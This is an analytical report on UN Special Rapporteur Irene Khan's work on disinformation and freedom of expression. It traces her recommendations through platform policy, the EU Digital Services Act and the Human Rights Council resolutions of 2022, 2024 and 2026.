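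The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not a treaty and do not legally bind companies. Khan accurately says that companies are "expected" to respect human rights, but in her recommendations she says they are "obliged" to do so under international law. Governments can create such an obligation by law, and Khan asks them to do so for due diligence, transparency and users' procedural rights.

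Above all, Khan calls on companies to review their business models, including how they collect data and sell advertising. When she wrote, it was unclear whether any large platform had done this as part of its due diligence. The companies had made some changes to political advertising, mainly creating public archives of ads, but the archives often held too little information and checks on advertisers were optional. Khan also wants companies to assess how their ranking systems spread falsehoods, regularly and before and after elections and major crises.

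Khan also asks platforms to let users appeal when a company labels a post, reduces its reach, or finds that their accounts belong to a coordinated inauthentic network. In 2021, users did not seem able to appeal any of these decisions, even though platforms could mistake a genuine campaign for such a network. She also suggests outside bodies such as social media councils, in which several groups would advise companies and hear complaints. Facebook had already set up an Oversight Board to review some of its decisions, but she thought it was too early to judge the board.

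Khan found that protection varied greatly between countries. The United States had voting information centres and advertisement libraries that most countries lacked, but even there Spanish-language resources received less money than English ones. According to one submission, only users in the United States had the full set of tools for flagging posts. If the vaccine story spreads in a language that few moderators read, parents who read that language are less likely to see a warning. If the platform mistakenly deletes someone's accurate correction, that person may be unable to appeal in their own language. She asks companies to spend more on local knowledge and to apply their rules consistently.

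Khan argues that consistent rules based on international law would also help companies refuse government demands for censorship. According to a report she cites, Facebook agreed in April 2020 to censor more "anti-State" posts in Viet Nam after the authorities took its servers offline and disrupted the service for seven weeks. Although such rules would strengthen a company's argument for refusing, they would not get its servers back online.

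Some governments want to stop platforms from deleting lawful posts. After several platforms suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, politicians in various countries proposed "must-carry" rules, which penalise companies for doing so. A Polish bill would have let a body largely under government control decide which posts platforms had to restore. Khan warns that such rules could be harmful if they ignore international law, including its ban on incitement to hatred. They are also hard to reconcile with her call to limit amplification, unless they distinguish between keeping a post online and promoting it. For example, a law could require a platform to leave a politician's lawful post on the politician's own page without requiring it to promote the post in anyone's feed.

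### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning requests like Khan's into duties. In 2021, she welcomed the draft Digital Services Act's focus on transparency and fair procedure instead of particular opinions, on condition that the regulator was independent. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public health, keep searchable advertising archives, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. It also lets people challenge a decision to reduce a post's reach as well as a decision to delete it, which fills a gap Khan identified.

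Enforcement has concentrated on transparency. In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading blue verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstruction of researchers. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms. This matters for the dispute about amplification, because outsiders have mostly had to study ranking through browser tools or with a company's cooperation. In February 2026 the Commission turned to product design and reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the Act by encouraging compulsive use.

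In her 2025 report, Khan calls the Act a promising example of "smart regulation", with some limitations. Her best evidence comes from Romania, where in December 2024 the courts annulled the presidential election over concerns about foreign manipulation on TikTok. The Commission opened an investigation, and TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and improved its labelling of political accounts before the new vote in May 2025. TikTok made these changes before any ruling or fine, though it may also have been responding to the scandal itself.

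Under the Act, the largest platforms answer to the Commission, a political body, so their oversight is less independent than Khan wanted. The Act also leaves the advertising model largely intact. It bans advertisements that target children through profiling, or anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as religion, but platforms may still earn money by holding users' attention.

### The platforms' retreat and Khan's final report

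Elsewhere the largest companies have moved away from what Khan asked for. In early 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Khan reports that Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for making major changes without first doing its own human rights due diligence. Meta had also shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow political posts, and X had priced many researchers out of its data. Meta, X and Google did not appear to have put safeguards in place before Jordan's election in September 2024.

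These decisions show the weakness of voluntary principles. Meta had publicly committed to the Guiding Principles but still did not assess the change before making it. In response, Khan asked any platform that abandons fact-checking to commission and publish an independent assessment, but the companies that most need such an assessment have the least reason to agree.

Her final report, which CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* dates to 11 June 2026, puts more weight on the companies' size. At the press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she said breaking the digital monopolies must become a priority because governments can hardly regulate companies this large. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* lists independent regulators, mandatory due diligence and interoperability among her proposals.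 Interoperability would let people on different services communicate, so a parent could leave a platform without losing touch with the school group. But smaller platforms that also depend on advertising might compete even harder for attention, so breaking up the largest ones would not remove the incentive Khan described in 2021.

Artificial intelligence has become more prominent in Khan's work. In 2021 she discussed it mainly as a source of faked images and unreliable moderation. Her 2025 report found that generative AI had interfered less in the 2024 elections than many had expected. She was more troubled by AI systems that choose what people see, and repeated that manipulating people's thinking without their consent breaches freedom of opinion. According to Media Rights Agenda, her 2026 report adds that AI-written search summaries draw readers and advertising income away from news organisations.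 Even accurate summaries therefore threaten the independent press, which her alternative to censorship depends on.

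## How governments and civil society responded

Khan presented her report to the Human Rights Council on 1 July 2021, and governments and civil society groups responded over two days. She called independent media, diverse and reliable information, digital literacy and "smart" regulation of social media "the obvious antidote to disinformation", according to a UN press release that Scoop (2021) republished.

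### The debate of July 2021

Several European governments shared Khan's concern about repressive laws. Ireland (2021) objected to internet shutdowns and to "vague and overly broad laws" that criminalise and censor online speech. Liechtenstein's ambassador, Kurt Jäger (2021), said such measures must end, and asked companies to be transparent about their business models as well as their moderation. The Czech Republic (2021) repeated Khan's point that a government must prove a direct causal link between a statement and the alleged harm, and called any restriction without that proof arbitrary. It also accused unnamed authoritarian governments of persecuting journalists for "fake news" while inventing false stories themselves.

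In its *National statement at the Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2021), published by its foreign ministry, DFAT, Australia spoke almost entirely about the threat of disinformation. It warned that disinformation could damage parliaments, public health and national security, and described the training it was giving officials and civil society in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. It did not mention governments that use false-news laws against their critics, although several of Khan's examples come from Southeast Asia.

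Ukraine led a group of states in a *Joint Statement on the Impact of Disinformation on Human Rights* (2021), which mattered more than any of the national speeches. The group accepted that fighting disinformation cannot justify censorship, and pledged not to run disinformation campaigns. But its main concern was governments that use falsehoods against other countries, as part of what it called "hybrid influence operations". Khan had left such campaigns out of her report. The group welcomed her attention to disinformation and took note of the report, but did not endorse its recommendations.

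Singapore, which Khan had criticised by name, defended its correction law in 2021. Other governments argued more fully for national control in 2022, when the Human Rights Council was considering a text for adoption.

### What civil society asked for

On 2 July ARTICLE 19 (2021) spoke for 11 organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now. They agreed with Khan about false-news laws and shutdowns, and also asked the Council to "recalibrate" every resolution dealing with disinformation to fully match her recommendations. This request was ambitious because it would have made one expert's reading of the law the Council's settled position.

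CHRI and FORUM-ASIA (2021), two human rights networks, pointed to a practical weakness in relying on more speech to counter disinformation. They said large fact-checking services work mostly in English and miss local languages and politics. They wanted fact-checking to be less centralised and asked Khan to hold regional consultations.

The Association for Progressive Communications (2021), a network that works on internet rights, welcomed Khan's recommendation that states and companies confront gendered disinformation, but asked her to refine her guidance and give them technical help. It described gendered disinformation as the use of false or misleading stories about gender and sex to drive women out of public life, and said that women from racial, ethnic and religious minorities were targeted far more often than their white colleagues. Its definition requires falsity, malign intent and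 coordination. The coordination requirement is questionable, because one man who invents a sexual rumour about a local candidate may drive her out of the race without anyone's help.

### The 2022 resolution

On 1 April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council adopted resolution 49/21, *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2022). Ukraine introduced it on behalf of a core group that included Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2022), France said the Council had never before adopted a resolution focused on how disinformation affects human rights.

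The Council "takes note" of Khan's report in the resolution, which in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval, but much of the text agrees with her. It strongly condemns internet shutdowns and warns against "vague and overly broad laws criminalizing disinformation". It favours publishing official data without waiting for requests, and reviewing companies' business models, including "the role of algorithms and ranking systems in amplifying disinformation".

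Such agreement is weak evidence that Khan influenced the drafters. Ireland had used the words "vague and overly broad laws" in July 2021, and human rights groups often use similar phrases. The definition of disinformation and the call on states not to sponsor campaigns clearly come from elsewhere, since they follow Ukraine's joint statement almost word for word. The passage on algorithms is more likely to reflect Khan's influence, because the joint statement did not mention business models and she had made them her main concern about companies, although Liechtenstein had raised them too.

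The differences show how far the Council was from doing what ARTICLE 19 had asked.

| Subject | Khan (2021) | Human Rights Council (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of disinformation | To cause serious social harm | To cause harm, or for personal, political or financial gain |
| Criminal law | Only for egregious incitement; repeal criminal libel | No vague or overly broad offences; nothing on criminal libel |
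| Falsehoods from the state | No statements that officials know, or should know, to be false | No disinformation campaigns |
| Companies | Should review their business models; states should require due diligence by law | States should encourage both |

Unlike Khan's definition, the Council's covers someone who spreads a false story about vaccines to sell a herbal alternative. But it also covers a candidate who misleads voters about a past job, because the candidate seeks political gain and the definition doesn't require serious harm to society. This breadth does little damage in a resolution, which creates no offences, but a government that copied the definition into its criminal code would have a law far too broad to comply with article 19.

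The Council objects to criminal laws that are vague or overbroad, while Khan also objects to prison sentences. If the Philippine bill were reworded so that every citizen could tell what it prohibited, its drafters could claim that the Council's warning about vague laws no longer applied, even with sentences of up to 12 years. They would still have to show that the sentences were necessary, because the Council says restrictions must meet "the principles of legality and necessity". The Council leaves out Khan's rule that suppressing falsehood is not a legitimate aim in itself.

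The Council also asks less than Khan does of governments that spread falsehoods. A health minister who repeats the vaccine story without checking it fails Khan's standard but has not run a disinformation campaign. The Council only "invites" states to "encourage" companies, so a platform that ignores the paragraph violates no requirement.

The Council affirms that states "play a central role in countering disinformation". A government could quote this line to support censorship, but only by ignoring the rest of the text, where the role consists mostly of publishing information, protecting the media and supporting education. Khan also gives states many responsibilities, but she puts at least as much emphasis on what they should stop doing.

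### Objections to the 2022 text

The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, but China and Venezuela put their disagreement on record by formally dissociating themselves from the consensus. China complained that the text placed "excessive emphasis on freedom of speech" and failed to identify the root causes of disinformation or its effect on the UN's human rights bodies. China also said the sponsors had ignored reasonable suggestions, including its own.

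Venezuela objected that the resolution questioned states' sovereign power to regulate and treated the freedom to seek and share information as absolute. In fact, the resolution refers to the conditions for restricting expression and to the "special duties and responsibilities" that the right carries. Venezuela's accusation that Europe had closed media outlets and censored journalists "in recent days" is harder to dismiss. It probably referred to the European Union's ban that March on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Banning an entire broadcaster is a drastic measure, and it is subject to the same three-part test as a false-news law.

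Indonesia supported the resolution but said national and subnational governments were in the best position to choose policies and laws because societies differ. It accepted that these must comply with the Covenant. On that condition, its position is compatible with Khan's. The Covenant leaves a government free to choose, for example, between school courses and a public information campaign, but any restriction on speech must meet the same test in every country bound by the Covenant.

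Pakistan joined the consensus while calling the draft "premature and rushed". It had sponsored General Assembly resolution 76/227 of December 2021, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on disinformation. Pakistan thought the Council should have waited. Khan had criticised Pakistan's law on removing online content, yet Pakistan agreed with her about platforms, blaming their profit-driven business model and opaque algorithms. It also wanted legal deterrents against incitement.

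Pakistan said it had been a victim of state-sponsored disinformation. China accused "certain States" of slandering other countries, and Venezuela accused some of the sponsors of running disinformation systems in their intelligence agencies. A government that thinks only its rivals conduct such campaigns can easily accept a call to stop them, which probably helped the sponsors avoid a vote.

### The Secretary-General's report

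The clearest documented use of Khan's work is in the Secretary-General's August 2022 report, *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights*, which the General Assembly had requested. It quotes her definition and cites her report for the finding that many government measures against disinformation raise serious human rights concerns. The Secretary-General also agrees with her that states cannot restrict expression for aims beyond those listed in article 19. His report is much closer to Khan's legal position than the Council's resolution is.

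The Secretary-General, however, describes Khan's definition of disinformation carelessly. His report says that she defines it "similarly" to two UN agencies, but they treat motives as irrelevant, while her definition requires intent.

The report adds to Khan's evidence and proposals. It cites a count by civil society groups that found at least 83 states had recently adopted laws on "fake news", disinformation or defamation. Khan's figure of 17 states covered only laws about the pandemic. The report favours rules that open platforms to outside scrutiny, rather than rules about individual posts. It also favours a "strong firewall" between the executive and any regulator, which is hard to reconcile with a system like Singapore's, where ministers decide what is false.

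Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had made similar points at a June 2022 Council panel requested by resolution 49/21. Global Issues' *Rise of disinformation a symptom of ‘global diseases’ undermining public trust* (2022) reports that she called for independent audits of social media companies and for researchers' access to their data.

### Armed conflict and violence against women's speech

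Khan returned to disinformation in two reports to the General Assembly. In 2022 she wrote about armed conflict, which brought in the cross-border campaigns she had set aside a year earlier. War complicates her original argument because the law of armed conflict permits some deception, such as faking a troop movement to mislead the enemy. But civilians need accurate information to find food, shelter and a safe road out, and Khan argued that human rights law, alongside the law of war, should protect their access to it. A false announcement that a road is safe can kill the people who believe it, which is a far more direct harm than in most of her peacetime examples.

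Khan's 2023 report dealt with gendered disinformation, on which the Association for Progressive Communications had asked for more guidance. She treated it as a threat to freedom of expression because it silences women and people who do not conform to gender norms. In the 2021 report, the speech at risk is mostly that of people accused of lying by a state. But when a campaign of fabricated sexual images drives a woman out of politics, her speech is at risk too, so courts and platforms have to weigh it against the speech of those who posted the images.

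On 3 April 2024 the Council passed a second *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2024), resolution 55/10, again without a vote. It drops the reference to Khan's 2021 report and cites her 2022 and 2023 reports "with appreciation". It also adds passages on the subjects of those two later reports, covering campaigns that worsen armed conflict and the use of intimate images and synthetic media against women in public life. In 2022, before Khan's report on the subject, the Council had already expressed concern about attacks on women, so she cannot have been the only reason for its interest.

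The 2024 text no longer cites the 2021 report, but it is closer to it in what it asks of states. The Council had mentioned independent media, journalists' safety and open official data only in the preamble in 2022. In 2024 it moved them into the numbered paragraphs, where it asks states to act, and called for "robust laws and policies" on access to information. ARTICLE 19's *UN highlights from the 55th session of the Human Rights Council* reports that the organisation worked with the sponsors and took part in the negotiations to keep the text based on human rights. Khan's ideas may therefore have reached the Council partly through groups that already shared them.

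### The Advisory Committee's study

Resolution 55/10 also asked the Council's Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study how disinformation affects human rights. Patrycja Sasnal wrote the study, according to the College of Europe's *Lies and Human Rights*, and the Council received it at its February to April 2026 session. The committee used the same definition as Khan, Marzan reports in *U.N. report warns disinformation threatens human rights*. That definition is narrower than the one the Council kept.

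The committee agreed with Khan that governments should avoid vague laws, teach media literacy in schools and require due diligence from technology companies. In *Human Rights Council*, a summary for the Amman Center for Human Rights Studies, Ahmed (2026) adds that the study found moderation especially poor in languages other than English. CHRI and FORUM-ASIA had said much the same about fact-checking five years earlier. The study also warned that mass surveillance violates privacy even when a government says it is fighting disinformation.

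Some of the committee's proposals go well beyond Khan's. It suggested that the Council use the universal periodic review, in which governments question one another about their human rights records, to examine how each state deals with disinformation. That would at least provide a regular occasion to ask a government about its own false statements, which Khan's recommendations lack. The committee also encouraged states to ban fossil fuel advertisements. Such a ban would cover accurate advertisements as well as false ones, so a government would have to defend it on grounds such as public health and explain why a rule against misleading claims was not enough.

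### The resolution of July 2026

The Council adopted a third *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* resolution (2026) by consensus on 6 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026). The sponsors' draft of 30 June appears to have passed unchanged, since UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026) notes oral revisions to several other resolutions but none to this one. The Council noted the Advisory Committee's study with appreciation but did not take up its proposals on the periodic review or fossil fuel advertising. It again cited Khan's 2022 and 2023 reports but not her 2021 report.

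The paragraphs on companies and on vague laws are the same as in 2022. Media Rights Agenda's summary lists proportionality among the principles that restrictions must meet, but the text itself still lists only legality and necessity.

The earlier resolutions used the term "hybrid influence operations", while the new one refers to "foreign information manipulation and interference", a term that EU officials use widely. The Council does not define it, which is risky because article 19 protects information that crosses borders, and governments often accuse human rights groups of working for foreign powers. The Advisory Committee described smears of this kind. A definition that required deception would protect accurate foreign sources, such as an exiled journalist whose reporting on a ministry the ministry would like to silence.

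The Council now also calls on states to address the harm to victims and to give them access to protection and, "where applicable", remedies. If someone falsely accuses doctors from a religious minority of poisoning children, a general media literacy campaign is not enough for the doctors, but civil damages or a published correction might help them. The Council does not say which remedies it means, and some governments would offer the criminal libel laws that Khan wants them to repeal.

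In another new paragraph, the Council encourages tools that show where digital content came from, such as watermarks and labels on AI-generated images. These tools could expose a fabricated video of a doctor confessing, but they would not help against the original vaccine story, which a man typed himself, or against real photographs with false captions, like those the Myanmar military used against the Rohingya. The Council also tells states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, repeating wording from a 2024 General Assembly resolution.

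The United States belonged to the core group in 2022 and, according to ARTICLE 19, still did in 2024, but the draft of June 2026 does not list it as a sponsor, most likely because President Trump ordered an end to US participation in the Council in February 2025. His administration is also hostile to the subject. An executive order of January 2025 accused the previous government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting disinformation. The number of states listed as sponsors on the draft fell from 48 in 2022 to 40 in 2026. Most of the 40 are European and none are African. Consensus means that no member demanded a vote, so it is weak evidence of how firmly governments elsewhere support the text.

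Some of what Khan wanted on criminal law appears in a separate resolution on freedom of expression, which the Council adopted on the same day. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026), the resolution urges governments not to impose disproportionate prison sentences or fines for media offences, and not to misuse libel laws against journalists. A government could accept that wording and keep criminal libel by saying it uses the law fairly.

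The two resolutions each asked the UN human rights office for a study. One will examine how people use AI to spread disinformation, including across borders, and the office must consult Khan's successor, Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, on it. The other will cover new threats to freedom of expression, including the laws that governments have passed in response. Both are due at the Council's sixty-seventh session, which should fall in early 2028.
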